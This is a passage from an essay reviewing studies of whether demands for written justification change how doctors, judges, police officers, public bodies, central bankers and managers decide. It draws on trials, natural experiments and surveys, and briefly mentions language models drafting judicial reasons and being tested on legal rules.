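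Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing antibiotics could have recorded a different diagnosis, one for which the drugs are acceptable. Persell and colleagues checked for this form of deception in their pilot and found no sign of it in the mix of diagnoses.

### After the alerts stopped

If doctors had come to share the guideline's view of antibiotics, they should have kept to it when nobody asked for reasons any more. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices for another year. The trial had also tested two other approaches. One was a list of alternative treatments, and the other was a regular email telling doctors how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. Some practices received more than one approach. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost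 in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing at the start and end of the follow-up year:

| What the practices had received | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Practices that had required a justification lost most of their advantage. *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Healio, 2017) reports that their rate of inappropriate prescribing rose by 6.5 percentage points relative to the control practices (95 per cent confidence interval 4.2 to 8.8). By the end of the year they were no longer significantly better than the controls. This looks more like Nguyen's limitation than a sign that doctors had internalised the guidance. Many seem to have avoided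 prescriptions they would have had to defend, but without changing their minds about whether those prescriptions were appropriate. Some may just have needed the reminder.

Doctors who had received the emails, which did not ask for reasons, were still prescribing significantly less than the controls, even after adjusting for the other approaches. Linder and colleagues suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of how these doctors saw themselves. If so, a score changed their standards more durably than a demand for reasons did. Nguyen fears that scores change people's standards in this way, though this score measured something worth caring about.

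### Why antibiotics are a favourable case

The trial tested accountability where it was most likely to help. Researchers already knew the right answer for nearly all of these patients, and the alert could state it in a sentence. The software also suppressed the alert for patients with conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, to whom the guideline might not apply. This removed many cases where a doctor might have had a good specialist reason to depart from the guideline.

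The doctors' original reasons were often poor. In their plan for the trial, Persell and colleagues argue that many doctors know the guideline but prescribe because they feel pressure from patients who expect a prescription. These doctors were already answering to a lay audience, their patients. Having to write to their colleagues gave them a reason to resist that pressure.

A similar alert for the paediatrician might state that babies with normal breathing and temperature do not need admission, and require her to type why she wants to admit this one. She could not type a reason that would satisfy a reader who has not seen the baby. The antibiotic trial cannot show what she would do, because the easiest reason to state in that trial was usually also the best medical reason.

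There is little other evidence. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviewed 17 studies of ways to influence doctors. Only two of them, the antibiotic trial and its pilot, had tested written justifications.

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that extended the method to older patients, randomising 60 practices near Chicago. Alerts discouraged doctors from ordering the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men over 75, and from ordering urine tests for older women without a specific reason. Doctors who went ahead had to give a justification, which then appeared in the patient's chart. In practices with the alerts, annual PSA testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 men, while in control practices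 it rose from 28.2 to 32.4.

Urine tests without a recorded reason also fell, by 5.5 more per 100 women than in the control practices. But doctors could lower this number by recording symptoms they would previously have left out, and Persell and colleagues accept that the result shows better documentation, not necessarily less testing. The total number of urinalyses, which better documentation alone would not reduce, fell only slightly.

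The alerts also warned of harms and described what most colleagues do, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the justification. Overtreatment of diabetes improved least, and there doctors saw an alert but did not have to write a reason. The writing may therefore have mattered, though taking a patient off a drug may also be harder than skipping a test. When the alerts stopped, PSA testing went back up, but the improvement in urine testing lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Perhaps that improvement lasted because doctors had formed a habit of recording their reasons.

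### Answering to a court

A doctor writing a note may also be thinking of a lawsuit. In the United States the final audience is often a jury, although expert witnesses tell the jurors what a competent doctor would have done. *Defensive medicine* means ordering tests or treatments, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to reduce the risk of being sued. It is the medical form of defensive decision-making, in which a person chooses an option they believe is second-best but safer for themselves. Managers do this too.

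Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, and 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine. However, the survey took place during a crisis over the cost of malpractice insurance, when doctors had an interest in showing that lawsuits were harmful. A doctor may also find it hard to say how far she ordered a scan out of fear of a lawsuit and how far out of a real, if slight, worry about the patient.

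Economists have therefore studied what happens when the law changes. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. But Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited*, found no fall in hospital spending when nine more states capped damages between 2002 and 2005, and spending on doctors' services for elderly patients rose by about 4 per cent. They re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found no drop after those either.

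Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared patients who could sue for negligence with patients who could not. Active-duty American soldiers treated in military hospitals could not sue, but their families could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, without measurable harm to patients.

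These results may be compatible. A cap limits the damages a patient can win, but the doctor may still have to defend herself in court, and her insurer would usually have paid them anyway. Immunity prevents the lawsuit. If doctors mainly dread having to account for themselves, immunity should change their behaviour more than a cap.

The national cost of defensive medicine is also uncertain. *National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimates it at $45.6 billion in 2008, about 2 per cent of American health spending. If Paik and colleagues are right about caps, the usual legal reforms would save little of that. Even so, the military study is better evidence that answering to outsiders changes treatment than the open notes research is, because it compares the care patients received rather than what doctors wrote about it.

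### Publishing surgeons' results

A *report card* is a public record of how many of a surgeon's patients died. It is a form of outcome accountability because it leaves the decisions to her, whereas a court asks her to defend them one at a time. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

The adjustment can include only what is in the records. Suppose the formula gives two men a 3 per cent chance of dying in surgery, but the surgeon can see that one of them is much frailer and puts his risk at 10 per cent. Surgery would still halve his chance of dying, which is 20 per cent without it. But if she operates on ten men like him, she can expect one death, where the formula predicts 0.3. She can protect her score by turning him away. She judges risk as well as ever and still acts on that judgement,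 but she now uses it to avoid patients who would make her look bad.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. Because surgeons choose whom to operate on, data on surgery patients alone would have been misleading. The researchers therefore also followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, and compared the two states with the rest of the country. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients. The sickest patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was an improvement. Overall, though, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

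Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) had found the opposite. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* reported that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole, and found no sign that elderly patients were losing access to the operation. The two studies disagree partly because they cover different groups of people. If surgeons turn away patients who are frailer than their records show, deaths after surgery will fall even if more people die without surgery.

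More recent research on angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a catheter, also suggests that public reporting makes doctors more cautious. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) compared elderly heart attack patients in three states that published results with those in nearby states that did not. In the reporting states, 37.7 per cent of patients had the procedure, compared with 42.7 per cent in the others. Massachusetts's rate was no different from that of the non-reporting states until it began to publish. But overall death rates did not differ significantly, so cardiologists may have withheld some procedures that would have helped and others that would have been futile.

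The public may not be the audience that matters most to surgeons. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate two reasons a surgeon might improve: the prospect of gaining or losing patients, and learning how she compared with other surgeons. Learning how she compared had about four times as large an effect. If that is right, showing surgeons their results privately might have achieved much of the improvement without giving them a public score to protect.

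## Do judges and police officers act on the reasons they write?

Researchers can seldom send the same patient to fifty surgeons, but they can give fifty judges the same case file and vary one document in it. If the change affects the judges' decisions, that document was among their reasons, whether or not they mention it. Researchers can also compare the decisions with the reasons judges state. Engel (2022) notes in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments, that judges have to give explicit and often written reasons for most of their decisions.

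### A ground that judges may not cite

China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier court decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for its own "Guiding Cases", of which it had issued only 92 by the end of 2017. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) traces the ban partly to a fear that case law would make judges too independent of the Communist Party. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, about 62 per cent said that earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions. But the ban gave them a reason to say so whether or not it was true. A year or two later, other judges told American interviewers that they did look to earlier cases for guidance.

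Liu and colleagues therefore watched judges decide a case. They gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province up to 50 minutes to decide an appeal by a general who had supplied an army that committed war crimes. The general knew about the crimes, but the supplies were for the war as a whole. The only legal question was whether help had to be aimed specifically at the crimes to count as aiding them. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and only one of the judges claimed to know anything about international criminal law.

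The researchers randomly assigned one of three earlier appeal decisions to each file. The strongest was the tribunal's real decision to overturn this general's conviction, disguised with a different name and army.

| Precedent in the file | Judges | Reversed the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly against the defendant | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| Weakly for the defendant | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Strongly for the defendant | 10 | 6 (60%) |

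Only 14 of the 48 judges (29 per cent) mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. Eight said they followed it and six rejected it. Yet computer logs show that the judges spent an average of about three minutes on the precedent and less than one on the statute, and that about two-thirds opened the precedent first.

Because the precedents were assigned at random, the ten judges with the strong one differed from the others only in that document and by chance. Chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in fifty. So some of the ten probably reversed a conviction they would have upheld with another precedent in the file, which makes the precedent one of their operative reasons. The pattern is much the same among the 34 judges who never mentioned a precedent, so the ban seems to have kept the precedent out of their written reasons but not out of their decisions. In Nguyen's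 terms, this is closest to deception, although leaving out a reason is milder than inventing one.

Perhaps some judges found the precedent's argument convincing. A judge who then wrote that help must be aimed at the crime would be giving a reason she really acted on, and leaving out only where she found it. But the briefs in every file argued the same question, and most judges without the strong precedent upheld the conviction. So it probably mattered that an appeal court had already accepted the argument in a case just like this one.

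Ten judges is a small group, and seven of the 48 wrote reasons that ignored the law or the facts. Without those seven, half the judges with the strong precedent reversed the conviction, and the evidence of a difference is weaker. The judges were anonymous, and no litigants, superiors or Party officials were watching, so nobody could have punished them for citing the precedent. They seem to have left it out from professional habit.

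In a parallel experiment, American judges generally mentioned the precedent and often claimed to follow it, but the researchers found that it had not influenced their decisions. In both countries, judges wrote the kind of reason that their legal system expects. A reader who relied on the opinions would have concluded that precedent influenced the American judges but not the Chinese judges, when the reverse was true.

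### Reasons written before and after the decision

The experiment also varied how likeable the general was, which no legal system counts as a reason. Chinese judges upheld 20 of 23 convictions when he was unsympathetic and 16 of 25 when he was sympathetic. That difference could be chance, but Engel reports a strong effect of the same kind among American judges.

Having to write reasons might protect decisions from such feelings. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave serving Chinese judges a case together with material that made them feel negatively towards the defendant. The material had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away. In a second experiment, making judges deliberate for a set period had a similar effect, so the benefit may come largely from stopping to think. Liu also found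 that delegating the writing, as many judges do to law clerks, reinforced their bias.

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that factors outside the law could influence Chinese judges, then looked at how those judges justified their decisions. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the result, changed which law they applied, and drew different conclusions from the facts. They also found or denied that one event had caused another, or that someone could have foreseen it.

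Suppose a tenant falls on a dark staircase, and the judge dislikes the landlord. She can write that any careful landlord would have foreseen the accident. If she liked him, she could write instead that nobody could foresee a fall on stairs the tenant had used for years. Both are ordinary legal arguments, and even another lawyer could not tell from either one that the judge's feelings had decided the case.

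These findings are compatible, and Engel attributes the difference to timing. A judge who has not yet decided may start to write down what the landlord did wrong and notice how little there is. Once she has decided against him, she only has to find an argument that leads to that result. Tetlock's participants behaved similarly once they had committed themselves to an opinion. Delegating the writing makes the problem worse because the clerk starts from the judge's conclusion and builds the best case for it, so the judge reads a competent argument for what she already believed.

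Writing first did not remove the bias altogether either, as far as Liu's results show. A judge can make up her mind before she starts writing, and then the order in which she fills in the form makes no difference. These experiments varied when judges wrote their reasons, not who would read them, so they are evidence about the effect of writing more than about the effect of an audience.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a court in Shenzhen that has adopted the less promising order, in which judges make an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judges revise those reasons. Liu and Li warn that this could strengthen a judge's existing errors and biases, as delegating to clerks seems to, but their experiment with judges gave mixed results.

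### When the rule gives an unfair result

In the landlord's case, the judge's reasons could follow her decision because "foreseeable" is a flexible word. Other legal rules are not flexible. Suppose a tenant has 30 days to appeal against an eviction and files on day 31 because she spent the previous week in hospital. The rule bars her appeal, but many people would think that unfair.

In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) report four preregistered experiments on cases where a legal rule conflicts with fairness. According to *Judicial Decision Making*, Bar-Ilan University's summary of the research, judges who gave written justifications kept more closely to formal legal rules and relied less on their own sense of fairness.

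So a duty to give reasons can change what judges decide, by moving them towards the ground that is easier to state. A judge can write "She filed a day late" in one line, and nobody can dispute it. To excuse the tenant, the judge has to explain why her excuse is good enough and why the next late tenant should not get the same treatment. Simonson's students also preferred a choice whose merits nobody in the class could dispute. Either what Nguyen calls limitation or what Nguyen calls guidance could produce these decisions.

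It is harder to say whether these decisions are worse. A judge who makes exceptions for people she feels sorry for will probably feel sorrier for some kinds of people than for others. Katz and Zamir list closer adherence to legal norms among the things that giving reasons is supposed to achieve. But a legislature that set a 30-day limit may not have wanted someone evicted for being in hospital, and an experienced judge may be good at recognising when a rule has misfired. If she recognises such cases better than she can explain them, some tenants will lose their homes because she has to explain her decisions.

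The flexibility of the law may also explain why written reasons restrain judges in some cases and not in others. A judge can interpret "foreseeable" to fit a decision, but can't do the same with a 30-day limit. Other experiments are consistent with this. Engel cites one in which legal training reduced the effect of stereotypes only when the rules people learned were simple and did not call for judgement. Bar-Ilan University reports that in another study, instructing judges to follow the plain meaning of a text significantly reduced the influence of sympathy.

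In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) later compared people with three language models in about 50,000 decisions of this kind. The models kept rigidly to the law when told to follow it, and having to give reasons hardly affected them, in contrast to the people.

### Judges who answer to voters

Opinions written in legal language go mainly to lawyers and other judges, and the public mostly sees results. In experiments that Engel reviews, people's support for a ruling depended most on whether they liked the outcome. The court's reasoning made no measurable difference to people who agreed with the outcome, but those who disagreed were more accepting if the ruling acknowledged that the losing side had a point. A judge who needs public approval therefore has more to gain from changing her decisions than from explaining them better.

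Many American judges need voters' approval to keep their jobs. Trial judges in 39 states have to stand for election, according to *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon 2004). In Pennsylvania, a sitting judge faces a yes-or-no vote every ten years. This looks like a weak form of accountability, since most voters know almost nothing about their judges, and judges seldom lose.

Huber and Gordon argue that a single case can sway voters because they know so little about judges. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man who had allegedly attacked a police officer. Voters are also much more likely to hear about a sentence that was too short than about one that was too long. If a judge gives a robber one year and he robs someone else after his release, the new robbery makes the news. If she gives him five years when one would have been enough, his complaints won't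 stand out, because nearly all prisoners complain. A judge who wants to be re-elected should therefore become harsher as an election approaches, even if she is already as harsh as her voters would like.

Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges about to face a vote gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than judges at the start of a term would have given in similar cases. The median sentence was about a year, so this is an increase of roughly a quarter to a third. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections. The higher figure is about 6 per cent of all the prison time in their data.

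Huber and Gordon controlled for the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, which depends on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, in case judges near an election happened to hear worse cases. They also controlled for changes from year to year, which they could separate from the effect of elections because judges' terms end in different years. When they compared each judge only with herself at other times, the estimate fell from about four months to three. Differences between harsh and lenient judges therefore cannot explain the remaining effect.

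Another explanation is harder to rule out: judges may be more lenient than the public and move towards its view when they need votes. In surveys from the 1990s, about 85 per cent of Americans said that courts were not harsh enough. If this explanation were right, a judge who was already harsher than her voters would become more lenient before an election, whereas Huber and Gordon predict that no judge would. They report that further tests favour their explanation.

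Plea bargains also make it harder to tell how much of the change comes from judges. In 45 per cent of the cases, the defendant had negotiated a guilty plea, which the judge then had to approve. If prosecutors hold out for longer sentences when they know that a judge is about to face voters, the election lengthens sentences partly through the prosecutors' decisions.

Voters' wishes also depend on what they have been told. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence was too lenient. A judge who sentences to satisfy voters who read the newspaper is therefore following an opinion that some of them would give up if they had sat through the trial.

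How severely the state punishes robbery is not a technical question, so voters can reasonably claim a say in it. But no view about punishment justifies giving a robber three extra months because his judge's term was nearly over. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) concludes from a wider review that judges overreact to the prospect of appeal, retention votes and promotion.

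Huber and Gordon studied sentences, not the reasons judges gave for them. A judge could justify 15 months in the same words as 12, by pointing to the victim's injuries and the defendant's record, and either explanation would be within her discretion. The timing of the sentences does offer a clue to the reasons she acted on. The data cover ten years, which is also the length of a term, so many judges would have finished one term and begun another. The same judges tended to be more lenient early in a term than late in one, which looks like one of Tetlock's elastic-band shifts. If they had permanently adopted the voters' standards, their sentences should have stayed long after the vote.

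### Police officers who answer to supervisors

Under American law, police officers should have reasons they can put into words. *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, allows an officer to briefly detain and question someone on the basis of "articulable facts" that suggest a crime. An experienced officer may feel sure that a man on a street corner is carrying a gun but, like the paediatrician who thinks a baby looks wrong, be unable to say why.

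In practice, New York's police officers recorded each stop on a form made up largely of tick-boxes, so they did not have to say much. They also had to write the details in a notebook, but did not have to hand these notes in. On 5 March 2013, the city's chief of patrol ordered them to photocopy their written explanation for every stop and give the copy to a supervisor after each shift. Lawyers suing the city over its use of stops had asked a court for a similar change only the day before, so officers probably had no warning.

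Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* examines about 830,000 stops made between 2008 and 2015 on suspicion of illegally carrying a weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5 per cent of these stops. On the day of the order, that share jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

The share of stops that turned up a weapon rose because officers made fewer stops, not because they found more weapons. Mummolo's eight estimates of the immediate drop in stops range from 31 to 121 a day, and five are statistically significant. The number of weapons found did not clearly change, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small drop.

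Suppose officers make 300 stops a day and find 10 weapons. If they make 100 fewer stops and still find 10 weapons, their success rate rises from 3.3 to 5 per cent. They can do this only if they already know which stops are least likely to turn anything up. They learned nothing about spotting weapons from the order, so their judgement must have been better than their earlier stops suggested. In the years before the order, many officers had claimed they could face consequences for reporting too few stops, which would have given them a reason to stop people they hardly suspected.

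Interviews with six officers suggest why the order worked. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said that supervisors used to read the notebooks only after a complaint or for a court case, but now seemed to be looking for a reason to penalise people. A third said that officers had to protect themselves and now stayed out of situations they would have got involved in a few years earlier. The officers were worried about their careers, but in this case that worry spared many people a pointless search. This is an example of what Elster calls the civilising force of hypocrisy.

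The prospect of having to explain each stop seems to have raised the success rate in March 2013, though the fall in stops may have contributed more. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* examines 2020, when stops fell dramatically at the start of the pandemic and again after the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Success rates generally rose then too, although nobody had introduced a new form, as economists would expect if officers drop their least promising stops first. But Mummolo points out that weapon stops in New York had also fallen sharply in 2012 while the success rate barely moved, so officers who make fewer stops do not always choose them better.

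Officers could also have improved their figures by recording unsuccessful weapon stops under other crimes. If they had, stops for other crimes should have become more common or less successful at finding weapons, and neither happened. Officers might also have failed to report some stops. Mummolo thinks this is less likely for officers in uniform, because a person they stopped could identify them in a complaint. The results for uniformed officers alone were nearly the same.

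The order did not remove every bad reason for a stop. Mummolo found no evidence that it closed the racial gap in success rates, which other researchers have taken as a sign that officers stopped non-white people on weaker suspicion. He found some evidence that success rates improved most in neighbourhoods with more white residents. An officer who is quicker to suspect a black man can usually still find an articulable fact to write down, much as the judges in Liu and Li's study could find a legal argument.

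The result also doesn't show that officers can do without their hunches. If a hunch is good, an officer may be able to work out what prompted it and write that down. The order probably had the most effect on stops based on neither a hunch nor a stated fact.

Supervisors read the officers' written suspicions and, as police officers themselves, could judge from experience whether they made sense. The public and the court had put pressure on the department, but the officers Mummolo interviewed were worried about their bosses. A lay reader might have accepted a stock phrase more readily, or might have rejected a sound reason that only another officer would recognise.

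The longer-term effects are less certain. Mummolo found no sign that homicides rose after the order, but officers found fewer weapons in the following years. The order may have contributed to that, but too much else changed to be sure. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *NYPD Stop-and-Frisk Activity in 2013* (2014) reports 191,558 recorded stops, with fewer than 13,000 in the last quarter, after a federal court had ruled against the programme in August. The annual total fell from nearly 700,000 in 2011 to below 10,000 by 2020. *Simulating Reform* (2026) contrasts these official figures with what it calls the persistence of stop-and-frisk. Mummolo's checks on reporting cover the period around the order, so they don't show whether officers later stopped fewer people or just recorded fewer of their stops.

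## How do public bodies and fund managers respond to outside scrutiny?

A public body that builds dams or regulates chemicals has to defend a whole programme, whereas judges and police officers usually explain one case at a time. It often has to answer to politicians who suspect it of favouring its friends, and it may respond by changing how it makes decisions. The new method can stay in use long after the original dispute.

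### Army engineers and the suspicion of favouritism

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams and flood defences, and every project helps some districts more than others. Members of Congress used to accuse the Corps of choosing projects as political favours. The historian Theodore Porter studied how the Corps responded, and Nguyen summarises his account. For over a century, the engineers weighed several kinds of value against each other and explained their conclusions in words. They did not use formal cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on a project's expected benefits and compares the total with the cost. Their explanations did not satisfy a congressman who thought they had passed over his state, because he could check a sum but couldn't tell an experienced engineer's judgement from a favour.

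Suppose the Corps can dam one of two rivers, and the southern dam would flood a valley that local people love. An engineer who knows both rivers might choose the northern one for that reason. In a cost-benefit analysis, the valley is worth the market price of its farmland, and people's love for it doesn't count unless somebody puts a price on it. Nguyen objects that the method neglects whatever has no financial value.

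According to the National Academies, the review board of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers already expected benefits to exceed costs by the 1920s. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made this a condition of federal involvement, counting benefits "to whomsoever they accrue". Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that early in the century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, so the Corps had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railways began to dispute the figures bitterly. Hostile scrutiny therefore seems to have changed engineers' discretion over the numbers more than their use of numbers. A railway could hire its own engineers, so the Corps was answering to experts as well as laypeople. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, describes the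 outcome as a "highly impersonal" form of public rationality.

Cost-benefit analysis could stop a project whose benefits were too small, but the result depended on the rules of calculation. One rule sets the discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year people must wait for it. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and prevents $6 million of flood damage a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those benefits are worth about $154 million today, so the dam passes. At 7 per cent, they are worth about $83 million, so it fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) notes that even projects Congress has authorised may struggle to get construction money if they fall short at the 7 per cent rate.

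Politicians who wanted a dam therefore had a reason to argue about the rules. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Letter from Congress to LBJ on Corps of Engineers Standards* (2016) reproduces a 1966 letter in which sixteen members of Congress protested to President Johnson about new cost-benefit standards for water projects. Most were senior members of the committees responsible for public works and spending.

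Favouritism also persisted despite the use of numbers. *The Political Economy of Pork* examines proposed Corps projects and tries to account for which would have been funded on merit, without the influence of congressional committees. It finds that political favours affected the choice of projects and made it considerably less efficient, but that efficiency and fairness also mattered a great deal.

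The Corps clearly changed the reasons it stated, and the legal test gave it grounds to refuse some projects. Nguyen also cites Porter's work as evidence that engineers came to use cost-benefit analysis as their main guide, which would mean the reasons they acted on also changed. That is plausible, but an engineer who already wanted a dam could also have kept looking for benefits until they exceeded the cost, and the file would contain the same favourable ratio either way.

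### Theatres and law schools

The National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American art with public money, faced similar suspicions in its early years. Nguyen takes the case from a history by the sociologist Jennifer Lena, who reports that congressional critics accused the endowment of mishandling its funds because plays it had supported did badly at the box office. The endowment could have replied that a play was daring or groundbreaking, but someone who can't judge plays can't tell that reply from an excuse for funding a friend, whereas ticket receipts are on the public record.

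A play that is sure to sell out may not need a subsidy, so a funder judged by ticket sales has a reason to support plays that theatres would have staged anyway. Nguyen illustrates both limitation and guidance by imagining how the endowment's staff might choose. The case establishes what Congress demanded, but not whether the endowment funded different plays or its staff changed their minds about what makes a good play.

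The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most law school administrators came to treat their school's ranking in the magazine *US News & World Report* as their main goal. Applicants use the ranking because they cannot judge legal teaching before they have had any.

Espeland and Sauder studied how administrators thought about the ranking, so their research is more direct evidence of the reasons administrators acted on than admissions figures would be. But a school can also change its goals by changing its staff. If deans who disliked the rankings left and schools replaced them with people who already cared about rankings, the reasons common in the profession would change even though few individuals had changed theirs.

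### What central bankers said after 1993

An accident at the US Federal Reserve allowed economists to compare what the same experts said before and after they knew that outsiders would read it. Staff of the committee that sets American interest rates had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the Fed had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members could assume that it would also publish those of future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

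Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, analysed the transcripts from 1989 to 1997, focusing on the 19 members serving when the news came out. They expected these members to care what politicians, financial markets and other people around the Fed thought of their expertise. Much of this mixed audience knows a good deal about monetary policy.

The researchers counted words, questions and numbers. They also used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimates how much of each speech is about each topic. They analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members presented their views of the economy, which they had weeks to prepare. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less opportunity to prepare. Better preparation should therefore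 show mainly in the first part, and conformity in the second.

After 1993, the average member spoke about 30 per cent more words in the policy discussion but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, so longer speeches had replaced some of the back-and-forth. But the economy had changed too, and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, so that anything affecting the whole committee equally would cancel out. In the reputation models, newcomers have more to gain from impressing people because their ability is less well known.

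The newer members seem to have prepared more. In the discussion of the economy, their use of numbers rose more than that of colleagues with 20 more years' experience at the Fed, and the difference was 48 per cent of the earlier average. They also talked more about data and covered a wider range of topics.

Newer members also became more cautious in the policy discussion. Compared with the same veterans, they cut their statements by an extra 34 per cent of the earlier average and their questions by 52 per cent, and they kept to a narrower range of topics. Hansen and colleagues used these topics and an earlier economist's record of who had voiced disagreement to estimate how likely each member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan. By this indirect measure, newer members became about 3.5 per cent more likely to go along with him.

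Neither result is entirely secure. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, and again found that newer members used more numbers, by almost the same amount. That estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it weakens the evidence from the rise after 1993. Newer members' greater attention to data topics is better evidence, because the repeated analysis found no such increase after October 1990. The shift towards agreeing with Greenspan stayed about the same size when the program sorted words into 70 topics instead of 40, but it was no longer statistically significant.

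Hansen and colleagues assessed whether the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of frankness by measuring how far other members took up the topics that each member had raised. Newer members became more influential, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. The effect was strongest from one policy discussion to the next. But newer members had started to stick to the committee's usual topics in those discussions, and anybody who does that will appear to predict what others say later. Their influence from the first discussion to the second in the same meeting is harder to explain this way, because in the first discussion they had been raising a wider range of topics than before.

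The study shows that members changed what they said. It did not test whether they set different interest rates, and Hansen and colleagues accept that their results do not show that policy improved. Newer members may have had better grounds for their views if they studied more data, but people can also collect figures to support views they already hold. The Bank of England has since tried to encourage its committee members to prepare without making them more cautious in debate. After an eight-year delay, it publishes transcripts of the day when members read out prepared statements, but not of the day when they debate.

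### Managers who protect themselves

A transcript can show that someone acted against her own judgement only if she admitted it at the time. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) explained to 950 managers in a large German public administration what a defensive decision is, then asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent of managers admitted to at least one, and 17 per cent said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

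One manager was fairly sure that a senior colleague was damaging the team, but kept him on to avoid a confrontation. Parts of the team's service had stalled for 16 months as a result. Another manager gave a job to an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although an outsider was better qualified. Avoiding conflict with peers or subordinates accounted for 35 per cent of the examples managers gave, and pressure from superiors for 19 per cent.

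The public and its representatives played a smaller part. Politics came up in 9 per cent of the examples. About a third of the managers said that elected local politicians directly influenced their work, but these managers did not report significantly more defensive decisions than the others. The survey is therefore mostly about answering to colleagues and bosses.

Managers reported more defensive decisions if their teams responded to failure by looking for someone to blame, and fewer if they felt able to speak up to their superiors. Artinger and colleagues treat how teams respond to failure as a major cause of defensive decisions, but they acknowledge that only an experiment could confirm this. The managers rated their teams and counted their defensive decisions in the same questionnaire, so someone who was unhappy at work may have answered both parts more negatively. According to the Max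 Planck Institute for Human Development's *Play it safe!* (2019), two of the researchers co-founded Simply Rational, a company spun off from the institute.

Artinger and colleagues think 2.5 is an underestimate because managers may not admit to protecting themselves, and because the superiors who passed on the invitations might have withheld some for fear of the answers. But the figure could also be too high. Of the 386 managers who offered an example, 88 described something the researchers did not consider relevant to defensive decisions. One example they did count was keeping a poor IT supplier because nobody had made the effort to find another, which sounds more like inertia than self-protection. If managers read the question this loosely, some of the decisions they reported were probably bad but not defensive.

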